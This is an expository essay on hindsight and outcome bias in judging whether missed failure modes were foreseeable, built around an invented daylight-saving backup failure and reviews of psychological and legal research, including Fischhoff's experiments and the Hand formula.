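# Hindsight bias in judging whether missed failure modes were foreseeable

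## Missed failure modes and the judgments made about them afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-1970s, and Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it. One of their opening cases is a malpractice suit in which a physician finds nothing on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. People who review plans face the same problem, because a flaw they missed seems obvious after the plan fails and makes them look careless.

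In a plan review or design review, a reviewer, usually someone other than the author, reads the plan before anyone carries it out and reports whatever seems likely to go wrong. A failure mode is a specific way in which a plan or design can go wrong when people carry it out. A missed flaw is a defect that was in the plan when it was reviewed but that the reviewer did not report.

### A backup at half past two

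In an invented example, an engineer at a small online furniture company proposes a backup plan for the order database. Every night at 02:30 local time, a scheduler (a program that starts other programs at fixed times) will copy the database to a second machine. A colleague reviews the plan in November, objects to two points about disk space and encryption, and approves the corrected version. The copies run without trouble for four months. On the last Sunday of March, the clocks go forward from 02:00 to 03:00, so there is no 02:30 and the scheduler skips the job. The main disk fails that afternoon. The newest copy dates from early Saturday, so the company loses a full day of orders that Sunday's copy would have saved.

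The company is made up, but the fault is common. *Schedule types in EventBridge Scheduler*, AWS's documentation for its cloud scheduler, uses a daily job at 2:30 a.m. as an example. The scheduler skips the job on the night the clocks go forward and resumes it the next day; in autumn, when 2:30 occurs twice, it runs the job once. In *daylight saving time messes up cron*, Gieben reported losing a night of backups to the spring change because they were all scheduled between 2:00 and 3:00 a.m. in cron, the standard scheduler on Linux and similar systems. In *Daylight Saving Time switch causes jobs to be skipped*, a thread on a commercial backup product's user forum, one participant found on 26 March that none of his jobs from 02:00 to 02:59 had run the day before. Another thought the easy fix was to start at 1:59.

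The review missed the defect partly because nothing in the written plan is wrong. "Every night at 02:30" reads the same whether or not the plan will work. Under the version of cron that Red Hat describes in *How are cron jobs affected when a Daylight Savings change occurs*, the scheduler runs a skipped job immediately after the clock jumps, and the furniture company would have had its copy. A schedule in universal time, which has no summer time, would also have worked. The plan fails when it is carried out with a particular scheduler, in a particular time zone, on one night of the year, and all three may be missing from the document.

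Other flaws can be found from the written plan alone. If the plan had called for keeping thirty copies of 50 gigabytes each on a 1,000-gigabyte disk, anyone who multiplied the numbers would have found the problem. Plans differ a good deal in how many of their flaws are of this kind. Reviewability here means how far reviewers can find the flaws in a class of plans by examining the plans before anyone carries them out.

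### What the reviewer had and what the critic has

In November the reviewer had the whole plan to check, other work to do that afternoon, and a long list of things that might go wrong. The second machine might not have room, or the copy might leave out the customer table. The alert for a failed job might go to nobody, or to someone who no longer worked there. Perhaps nobody had tried restoring from a copy, or the copying would slow down the shop for customers in other time zones. If the reviewer thought of forty such problems and had two hours, each would get three minutes, and most would turn out to be nothing.

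The critic who reads the plan in April already knows that the 02:30 job did not run on the night the clocks changed, so he goes straight to the line with 02:30 in it. He doesn't have to decide which of the forty worries deserve the time, and he never considers the thirty-nine that came to nothing. He has outcome knowledge, which means that he knows how the plan turned out while judging decisions that people made before anyone could know.

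*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes information that only the decision maker had, information that only the later judge has, and information they share. When a critic judges a reviewer who missed a flaw in a plan, both have the text of the plan, but only the critic knows about the failure. People tend to forget what only the reviewer had, such as a remark from the plan's author that all the company's machines ran on universal time. If the critic doesn't know about such things, the failure is some evidence about them. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a decision ended badly can reasonably start from the hypothesis that it was a bad decision. Using the outcome becomes a mistake when the critic already has everything relevant that the reviewer had, and the outcome still changes the verdict.

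### Foreseen, foreseeable, probable, negligent

Somebody at the furniture company will say in April that "this was foreseeable". That remark can mean at least four different things, and the backup case helps distinguish them because some are true of it and others are not.

People had known about this failure mode for years. By April 1999 someone had reported it to the software company Red Hat, in an exchange preserved as *cron skips jobs on first day of DST*. A maintainer replied that the right behaviour was unclear and had the manual page changed to warn users. In 2002 another user pointed out that the manual page in a newer release didn't mention daylight saving, so a careful reader of that edition could still have missed the problem. The existence of a warning somewhere shows very little about what a particular reviewer could have been expected to think of.

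A failure's foreseeability is how likely a competent person with the reviewer's information, time and task was to anticipate it, so it is a matter of degree. If a hundred competent engineers had received the same plan and the same two hours, and fifteen had named the clock change, its foreseeability would be 15 percent. The figure depends on the task. Engineers asked only to check the schedule would presumably do much better, and engineers told to look at encryption would do worse.

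How probable the failure was depends on whether "the failure" means the skipped copy or the lost orders. With that scheduler and time zone, the copy was practically certain to be skipped every spring. Orders would be lost only if the disk also failed in the one day before the next copy. If the disk has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, the flaw had about a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing lost orders. Neither probability shows how foreseeable the failure was, since the skipped copy was nearly certain and yet eighty-five of a hundred engineers in the imagined trial did not think of it.

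A reviewer may also be blamed for negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken given what could be known at the time. Courts have their own tests for negligence, but they agree on the restriction to that time. Giroux, Coburn and colleagues write in *Hindsight bias and law* that legal decision makers should consider only what was known when the events took place. If the company's checklist had a line about clock changes and the reviewer ticked it without looking, that was negligent, even though the chance of losing orders was tiny. If the manager had instead asked for a one-hour check of the encryption, missing the clock change was probably not negligent, even though the copy was certain to be skipped and Amazon's documentation contains the exact case.

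A standard of reasonable care has to weigh the time the reviewer would have needed to find the flaw in November, when finding it meant looking into every worry that seemed about as serious. Moving the job to 01:59 takes a few seconds, but only once somebody has found the flaw, so the ease of the repair doesn't show that the reviewer was careless.

### Three biases that are easy to confuse

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how much risk was apparent beforehand. The critic in April thinks a sensible person in November would have seen considerable risk, when sensible people in November saw hardly any. Roese and Vohs carefully distinguish this from ordinary learning, because experienced decision makers tend to object that people naturally know more afterwards. They answer that whether it is bias or learning depends on how people use the new knowledge. The company should use what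 it learned in March to fix the schedule and check its other plans for the same flaw, but it is an error to use that knowledge to judge the person who did not have it.

Outcome bias means rating a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when the estimate of its risk stays the same. Baron and Hershey isolated it by telling people the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Both versions state the 8% risk, so people didn't have to make an estimate that hindsight could inflate, yet they rated the physician's decision lower when the patient died. At the furniture company, a manager who fully accepts the one-in-a-thousand figure but marks the review down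 because the orders are gone is showing outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey described how an outcome can affect people's judgment of a decision both directly and by changing how probable they think the outcome was. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people about the 2012 Games and found that perceived success and perceived foreseeability had independent effects on how people evaluated decisions. This suggests that, at least in that setting, correcting people's estimates of foreseeability would still leave some unfairness in their evaluations.

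The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they judge someone who does not know it. It can occur without a failure or a past event, as when a writer can't see why readers stumble over an abbreviation. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) gives the example of an 11-year-old who can't understand how his little sister still believes in Santa Claus. The paper uses the term almost interchangeably with hindsight bias, and the two do overlap when the knowledge is the outcome of a past event. The wider term is useful for cases such as the engineers who dealt with the lost orders and will now probably overestimate how many new reviewers, who have never heard of the incident, will notice a 02:30 job in next year's plan.

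Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, put it into a formula. An informed person is trying to guess an uninformed person's estimate, and what comes out is a mixture:

guess = *w* × (informed estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed estimate)

When *w* is zero, the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside perfectly, and when it is one, he behaves as if everybody had it. Suppose the November reviewer would have given the backup a 2% chance of failing within the year. The critic knows it failed, so his own figure is 100%. If his *w* is 0.3, he will believe a reasonable reviewer would have said 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 31%. A reviewer who approves a plan with that chance of failure does look reckless. Camerer and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses and still found the bias, though trading in a market reduced it by roughly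 half.

Ghrear and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against explaining this bias as self-centredness, the assumption that others are like oneself. Young children who had seen what was inside a set of toys overestimated a puppet's knowledge of the contents, but children who had not seen inside did not overestimate the puppet's ignorance. If adults are similar, critics who know the flaw will overestimate what the reviewers knew, while critics who don't know it will not make the opposite mistake.

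### The three parts of hindsight bias

Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) argued in *How many hindsight biases are there?* that the term "hindsight bias" covers three separable things: a distorted memory of one's own earlier estimate, a sense that the outcome was inevitable, and a sense that it was foreseeable.

Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, used separate questions to measure memory, inevitability and foreseeability. Participants listened to everyday stories that were stopped before the end. For memory, they rated how well they expected the story to turn out, and later tried to recall that rating. For inevitability, they said how far they agreed that the outcome was "essentially determined" under the circumstances. For foreseeability, they responded to the statement "I know how the situation will turn out" and,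 after hearing the ending, to the same statement in the past tense.

Hindsight's effects on memory, foreseeability and inevitability need not move together. In studies of political elections by Blank, Nestler and colleagues, the memory and foreseeability effects were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs see the three as stacked levels, in which believing that one foresaw an event brings with it a belief that it had to happen, though they call the evidence for this sparse. People who suffer a loss they could have prevented sometimes rate it as less foreseeable afterwards, perhaps because this spares them some self-blame, but Groß and Bayen describe the findings on this as mixed. If it does happen, the reviewer and the critic could look back at the same backup plan and sincerely come to disagree about how foreseeable the failure was.

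When people judge someone else's review, the sense of foreseeability matters most. Memory distortion has little effect, since the critic usually made no estimate in November that he could misremember. The sense of inevitability can even be correct. The 02:30 copy was bound to fail that night, and somebody can believe this while also believing that no ordinary reviewer would have noticed. The harm comes when "it was bound to happen" becomes "I would have seen it", and then "the reviewer should have seen it". *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of an experiment with 84 German judges, reports that knowing the outcome affected findings of negligence by inflating the judges' sense of foreseeability.

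The word "foreseeability" has two meanings here. Psychologists mostly use it to mean how foreseeable a failure seems to someone looking back. The definition given earlier is how likely a competent person was, in November, to anticipate the failure, and the later impression can be badly wrong about that.

### Reading the plan a second time

After a failure, most organisations hold an informed review, a second review by people who know that the plan failed and usually how. This is a good way to find out what went wrong but a poor way to find out what the first reviewer could have caught, because the new reviewers already know where to look. The alternative is a blinded re-review, in which people who don't know the outcome examine the plan again. They review a mix of failed and sound plans, so they can't infer that a plan failed from being asked to review it.

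A blinded re-review measures a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of plans containing a given flaw in which reviewers name that flaw without knowing the outcome. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans to which reviewers raise an equally strong objection. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who writes "this schedule will fail" on every plan will catch every bad schedule without helping anyone tell the bad schedules from the sound ones.

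Organisations seldom collect these numbers, so they judge what review can do largely from failures they have already explained. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) name two practical dangers in their overview *Hindsight Bias*. The bias makes the consequences of other people's decisions look more foreseeable than they probably were, and it may limit learning from experience, because people who think they knew it all along see no reason to change how they think.

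Both dangers apply when people rely on review to catch flaws in plans written by AI systems. They have to estimate how many flaws the review will catch before anyone carries out the plan, and their main evidence is past failures. If each missed flaw looks obvious in retrospect, they will naturally blame the reviewer and conclude that a more careful one would be enough. They may be right, but most competent reviewers might also have missed the flaw, in which case the plans are harder to review than they seem. A review by someone who already knows about the flaw isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

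## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of the evidence

A critic who knows that a plan failed reads the same words as the original reviewer but gives them different weight. Fischhoff set out to measure that change in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Historians had long complained that past events look inevitable, but the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Fischhoff tested whether adding one sentence about the outcome was enough to make it look inevitable.

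### One war with four endings

In the first experiment, people read about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. Some facts favoured the British, such as the small number of Gurkhas (about 12,000). Others favoured the Gurkhas, who fought bravely in mountains they knew while the British troops suffered from heat and cold. Participants then gave each of four possible endings a probability, with the four adding up to 100%.

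One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, Fischhoff added a last sentence that gave one of the endings as what had really happened. The British won the war, so three of these four groups read a false ending. If knowing the outcome simply helped people see where the evidence pointed, a false ending should not have raised anybody's estimate of how likely that ending was.

These are the average probabilities from the 100 English-speaking students who read about the war:

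| Ending | Group that read no ending | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients, Mrs Dewar and George. He ran the war and the near-riot twice with different people, making six small experiments in total. By the paper's figures, 367 students at two Israeli universities took part, usually in groups of 16 to 20, and some read two cases. Each experiment had four endings, and in all 24 comparisons people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

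Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", though only 2.1% of participants who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The group that read that the Gurkhas won still gave that outcome less than a 50% chance, but now considered it the most likely of the four possible outcomes.

On average, the extra sentence roughly doubled the odds people gave an ending, and it had more effect on unlikely endings. Part of that difference may come from the calculation itself. If a group of 20 gives an ending a low figure by chance, that figure makes the ending look unlikely and the rise look large.

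Everyone in these experiments saw a list of the four possible outcomes, but a plan reviewer has to think of a failure mode himself before he can judge how likely it is. The gap between foresight and hindsight could therefore be much wider for missed flaws than it was for the Gurkha conflict.

### Which facts seemed to matter

Participants also rated each fact's relevance to the outcome on a scale from one to seven. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, participants who had not been told the outcome rated it 4.28, those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. The officers' lesson helps explain a British victory but has little bearing on a defeat.

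Other ratings are harder to explain by the ending people had read. People who had read no ending rated the Gurkhas' small number as the most relevant fact, at 6.00. The rating was lower in every group that had read an ending, including the group that had read of a British victory, although being outnumbered would help explain why the Gurkhas lost. Each of these averages comes from fewer than 20 people, and the scale did not record which outcome a fact supported. Fischhoff relied instead on the overall pattern that, in all six experiments, the facts people considered relevant depended on the ending they had read. The average relevance of all the facts hardly changed, so knowing the outcome mostly made some facts seem more relevant and others less.

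In two of the experiments, Fischhoff asked how much people had relied on the passage and how much on general knowledge. People who knew the ending relied less on the passage. He suggested that knowing what happened helps people know where to look for reasons. Something similar happens when, after the backup fails in March, a critic finds the page of scheduler documentation that describes the clock change.

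### Answering as if one did not know

Fischhoff granted that some of the rise could be legitimate learning, since a person who has studied several such wars may be right to revise an estimate after hearing how another one ended. His second experiment avoids this difficulty by asking eighty students in a statistics class to read all four cases, each with an ending, and answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The correct answer is then the one given by people who don't know the ending.

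Students asked to ignore the ending they had read could hardly do so. On average, they rated it 9.2 points more likely than uninformed people had, compared with 10.8 points for participants who weren't asked to ignore it. Their ratings of the facts also shifted. Those who tried to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway. One weakness of the experiment is that Fischhoff took the uninformed figures from his first experiment, where some of the students came from another university.

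His third experiment, which had its own uninformed group, comes closest to the position of someone judging a reviewer. Ninety-four students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Guessers who did not know the outcome either thought the others would give a Gurkha victory a 24.5% chance. Guessers who had read that the Gurkhas won thought the others would give it 42.6%. Across all the cases, this difference averaged 8.7 points. The guesses made without knowing the outcome were quite accurate, differing from the uninformed students' actual answers by about 3.5 points on average. Guessers seem to have assumed that others would think as they did, which works well unless only one of them knows the outcome.

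Fischhoff also describes a study with Ruth Beyth that tested people's memory of real predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Quite a few events that they had originally considered very unlikely did occur, but they remembered giving very low estimates to almost none of the events that occurred. A reviewer who remembered his predictions this way would see little reason to improve them.

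### From the outcome to an obvious flaw

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that when people learn an outcome, they immediately fit it together with everything else they know about the event. They do this so easily that they don't notice their understanding of the event has changed.

In the invented backup case, the critic learns that no copy ran on the night the clocks changed and works backwards. The copy is missing because the scheduler skipped the job, and it skipped the job because there was no 02:30 that night. Each step back has one obvious predecessor, whereas in November each line of the plan could have led to many different problems. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could get lost. Roese and Vohs describe a similar argument by Dawes, that people can appreciate that many causes may lead to many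 outcomes when they think about the future, but when they look back they fix on the one outcome that occurred and neglect the role of chance.

Once the critic has a causal story, the facts that fit it seem more important. "02:30 local time" was one detail among dozens in the plan, and now it looks like the most important line. Four months of successful copies were decent evidence in February that the schedule worked, but now they seem irrelevant. The critic leaves the disk space and the encryption out of the story, though they took up much of the reviewer's afternoon.

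Roese and Vohs report experiments in which people's thoughts and memories shifted to fit the outcome they knew. Louie told people that a company's stock had risen or fallen, and the thoughts about the company that came to mind mostly matched that result. In a study by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered details in ways that fitted it.

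Finally, people mistake an easy explanation for an obvious risk. In experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people produced either two explanations for something that had happened, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. Those who produced two showed more hindsight bias, although they had fewer reasons to expect the outcome. The effect disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to attribute the feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. The clock change probably seems more foreseeable than a flaw that takes ten pages to explain, because it can be explained in one sentence. But the length of an explanation is weak evidence of how many reviewers would have found the flaw.

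### Other explanations, and the part played by surprise

Fischhoff also considered anchoring, in which people start from a salient number and usually adjust it too little. A critic who knows the failure happened starts from 100% and lowers the estimate only until it seems reasonable. If anchoring were the whole explanation, people who could not explain an outcome should overestimate its likelihood about as much as people who could. Anchoring alone also doesn't explain why knowing the outcome changed how relevant Fischhoff's participants rated the facts.

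Hindsight bias may also arise because people forget their original estimate and rebuild it from what they now know. If so, the bias should be smaller when they remember the estimate well, and Roese and Vohs accept that thinking harder about a question the first time reduces the bias. But participants in Fischhoff's three main experiments showed the bias even though they had made no earlier estimate to forget.

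On a broader version of the memory account, learning an outcome changes the knowledge people use both to recall old estimates and to make new ones. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* summarises a 2023 test of this idea by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur. People remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the true values than they had been, even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. Anchoring on the correct answer cannot explain this, because they had not seen it. The bias also occurred alongside better estimates for new objects, so it may partly be a side effect of learning something useful.

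Surprise matters most if hindsight bias comes from making sense of what happened. A surprising outcome makes people look for an explanation. If they find a good one, the surprise goes away and the outcome seems foreseeable. If they don't, the surprise remains, and they may take it as a sign that nobody could have known. The bias should then shrink or even reverse, in which case the outcome seems less foreseeable afterwards than it did before. Roese and Vohs cite about a dozen papers for the conclusion that surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people work out a coherent explanation.

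If that is right, people's opinion of the November review should change during the week after the failure. On Monday nobody can explain the missing copy, and nobody blames the reviewer. By Wednesday somebody has found the clock change, and it seems that anyone should have spotted it. The staff now know the cause, but they have learned nothing new about what the reviewer could have noticed.

Motives can increase or reduce hindsight bias. Self-protection can make a preventable loss seem less foreseeable, but Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders tend to claim afterwards that they knew it would happen. For example, Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters showed more hindsight bias after his 1999 election defeat than his opponents did. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) thought the pattern of results pointed mainly to cognitive causes rather than motives.

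More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. Sense-making probably matters most for a critic of somebody else's review, because the critic usually has a very convincing account of how the failure happened.

### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated the average size of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies and found what they called a small correlation (*r* = .17) between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average *d* of .39 (95% confidence interval .36 to .42), where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

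The two results are close, since a correlation of .17 converts to a *d* of about .35 when the groups are of equal size. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of .39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 of 100 people who don't. With no effect, that number would be 50. The two groups' estimates still overlap a great deal. Fischhoff found a somewhat larger effect, with slightly over 70% of his informed participants giving estimates above the uninformed average.

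A small average shift can still change a verdict that is close to the line between "reasonable" and "careless". Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people might make a different decision because of the bias. Their lowest estimate was 0%, and their highest was between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. So most critics would probably reach the same verdict on a reviewer whether or not they knew the outcome, but one or two on a panel of ten might not.

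The size of the effect depends on the conditions of the study. Both meta-analyses found larger effects with "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A failed plan is a real event with a bad outcome, so these comparisons suggest an effect below the average. But a clear causal explanation tends to increase the effect, and people who judge a missed flaw nearly always have one, so .39 may not be an accurate estimate for them.

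Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Guilbault and colleagues also found that attempts to increase the bias worked, but attempts to reduce it did not.

### Repeating Fischhoff's experiment

Recent replications of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it very closely with 890 people and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists an average *d* of 0.60 for this replication, well above the meta-analytic averages. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608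 people, for which FORRT lists a *d* of 0.40.

Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil for the preprint *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, fixing their plan before they collected the data. Unlike the earlier work, they found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowing the ending. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled all the comparisons and got a *d* of 0.12. The reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided around that value that it may contain a misprint, so it is hard to tell how precise the estimate is.

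FORRT lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's paper, the second failure being a 2024 work by Pinto. Like Seda's, Pinto's work deals with depressive symptoms, and its main finding is worded almost identically, so the two may report the same study. If so, there is one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants.

The failure in Brazil is a reason to doubt that the effect is the same size across populations and materials, but it doesn't cancel decades of other results. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias as appearing in a wide variety of experiments and real settings.

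### Rating a decision when the odds are known

Outcome bias appears even when people know the odds, as in Baron and Hershey's case of the heart operation with an 8% death rate. That case came from a small 1988 experiment in which 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. Each student saw the same decision with both a good and a bad outcome. Some gave both versions the same rating because they remembered their earlier answer, which would have made the effect look smaller.

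Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer a question about the operation's 8% death rate. Ratings ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the study can't show how much of the gap is extra credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

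These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single case. Many participants may not have thought it was a mistake to use the outcome. Only 44 said they should leave it out of the rating, and even they gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 compared with 0.96. A manager who marks a reviewer down after a failure may therefore be following a rule he would openly defend, in which case a correct estimate of the risk would not change his mind.

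*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a large public dataset of survey answers, includes a version of the physician's decision. The researchers gave it to 2,058 people in the United States, and again to the same people about a month later. Both times, people rated the decision more favourably after a success than after a failure.

This version differs from Baron and Hershey's in that the operation that succeeded carried the greater stated risk. When the risks are equal, an unbiased judge should rate both decisions the same. Here an unbiased judge should prefer the decision that failed, since that physician chose the safer operation, but people preferred the riskier one that had turned out well. The gap between the two ratings therefore probably understates the effect of the outcome, because any attention people paid to the risk would have narrowed it. For the same reason, the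 gap is not directly comparable with those that Aiyer and colleagues measured. If the failed operation had carried the greater risk, the experiment would have shown very little, because a lower rating for the failed decision could have been sensible.

Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer as each participant, based on that person's other survey answers. The simulated participants showed no outcome bias. They all rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct" whatever the outcome, which left little room for a difference. In another problem, about 45% of real participants but only 4% of simulated ones refused a vaccine that carried some risk of death. The missing bias may therefore reflect a general tendency to favour medical treatment rather than an ability to set outcomes aside.

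## How outcome knowledge raises findings of negligence

Courts hear negligence claims only after something has gone wrong, so judges and juries nearly always know the outcome and have to set it aside. If hindsight makes the harm look more probable than it did beforehand, they may call a defendant negligent for skipping a precaution that they would also have skipped without knowing the outcome.

### The Hand formula

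American lawyers often define reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) point out in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that legal treatises and jury instructions both use the Hand formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L). P has to be the probability before the accident. Bills and repair estimates often establish B and L, but unless an expert gives the court a figure for P, the judge or jury has to estimate it afterwards.

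Suppose the furniture company keeps its fabric under an old warehouse roof. A yearly inspection and repair would cost €2,000 and reliably prevent leaks, and a leak would ruin fabric worth €20,000. The manager puts the probability of a leak, P, at 5% a year. The expected loss is then 0.05 × €20,000 = €1,000, which is less than the inspection costs, so he skips it. The roof leaks. A judge who believes P was 20% calculates an expected loss of €4,000 and finds the manager negligent. They disagree only about P, and their estimates fall on either side of 10%, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of the inspection.

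A judge who knows that the roof leaked needs little hindsight bias to reach an estimate of 20%. In the curse-of-knowledge formula of Camerer and colleagues, he reaches it if *w*, the weight he gives to his own knowledge, is about 0.16, and a *w* just over 0.05 takes him past 10%. If the inspection had cost €15,000, he would have to put the chance of a leak above 75% to find negligence, which takes a *w* of about 0.74. Hindsight is therefore most dangerous to defendants when the missing precaution looks cheap, as the repair of a missed flaw usually does.

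### A bridge operator for the winter

Kamin and Rachlinski based an experiment on the Hand formula. In their story, the city of Duluth has put a drawbridge across a river that usually freezes in winter. Ice or debris could catch under the bridge, dam the river and flood the banks. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge in time, but would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. Under the formula, the city should pay for the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

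Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to a recording that lasted about half an hour. Twenty-five heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. The others heard a trial. The city had decided not to hire the operator, a loose barge and ice had blocked the river during the bridge's first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. In both versions, the same actors played six witnesses and gave nearly the same testimony, some of it reassuring and some not. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector hadn't seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector remembered four or five in forty years, though he couldn't recall the occasions.

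Both groups received the 10% rule, and the judge told the trial group to use only the information available when the city made its decision. In the committee version, 6 of 25 people (24%) wanted the operator, and the other 19 chose to go without one, as the city had. In the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city negligent for not having one.

The remaining 25 participants heard the same trial with extra instructions meant to counter hindsight bias. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer also invited them to imagine a winter without a flood, with an operator sitting uselessly in a booth. Fourteen of the 25 (56.0%) still held the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected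 that participants had missed or ignored the instructions, or that just thinking about alternatives was not enough. In the experiments where a similar technique had worked, people had to state reasons why events might have turned out differently.

The groups were small, so a rough 95% interval for the difference between the committee and the two trial groups combined is wide, from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

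The probability estimates show hindsight bias less clearly than the verdicts do. People in the trial groups gave higher estimates overall, but the averages were close among people who reached similar decisions. Those who wanted the operator in foresight averaged 15.9%, and those who held the city liable in hindsight averaged 17.8%. Among those who decided the other way, the averages were 7.0% and 6.5%. Weighted by the number of people in each group, these averages come to about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight, on either side of the 10% line. Many participants picked 5% or 15%. Some of them may have decided first whether the city was to blame and then chosen a number to match, and Kamin and Rachlinski accepted that their data couldn't rule this out. If so, part of what looks like hindsight bias may be outcome bias, because the flood would have affected the verdict without first changing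 anyone's estimate of the risk.

Voting to fund a salary in a budget is also a different task from assigning blame. Kamin and Rachlinski answered that both groups had the same rule to apply, and that if trials inherently make people harsher, defendants are still worse off. They also acknowledged that the foresight judgments might be the mistaken ones, since people may underestimate the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. In that case the trial groups could have judged the flood risk more accurately, but the city would still have faced a standard that few people applied before the flood. A real jury would also have heard that the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, an instruction Kamin and Rachlinski left out to keep the versions parallel.

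### Judges

Judges have training and practice that undergraduates lack, but the evidence on whether this protects them from hindsight bias is mixed. In an experiment that Oeberst and Goeckenjan published in 2016 and Palo Alto University summarises, 84 German judges each read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. The judges were attending training courses, were 31 years old on average, and had between one and eight years of trial experience. They showed hindsight bias: knowing the outcome made the harm seem more foreseeable, which led to more findings of negligence.

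Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur, and the answers did not differ between judges who knew the outcome and judges who didn't. They suspected that the two groups had understood the question differently, since those who knew the outcome would think of that particular harm and the others had to guess. The result is compatible with what happens after a plan fails, when people who would always have agreed that something might go wrong come to think that this particular failure was easy to foresee.

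In *Judging by Heuristic* (2002), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich discuss systematic errors in judges' reasoning. In an experiment they first published in 2001, they gave 167 US federal magistrate judges problems that test for five such errors, including hindsight bias, and found all five. The judges did somewhat better than laypeople on two of the errors, but not on hindsight bias.

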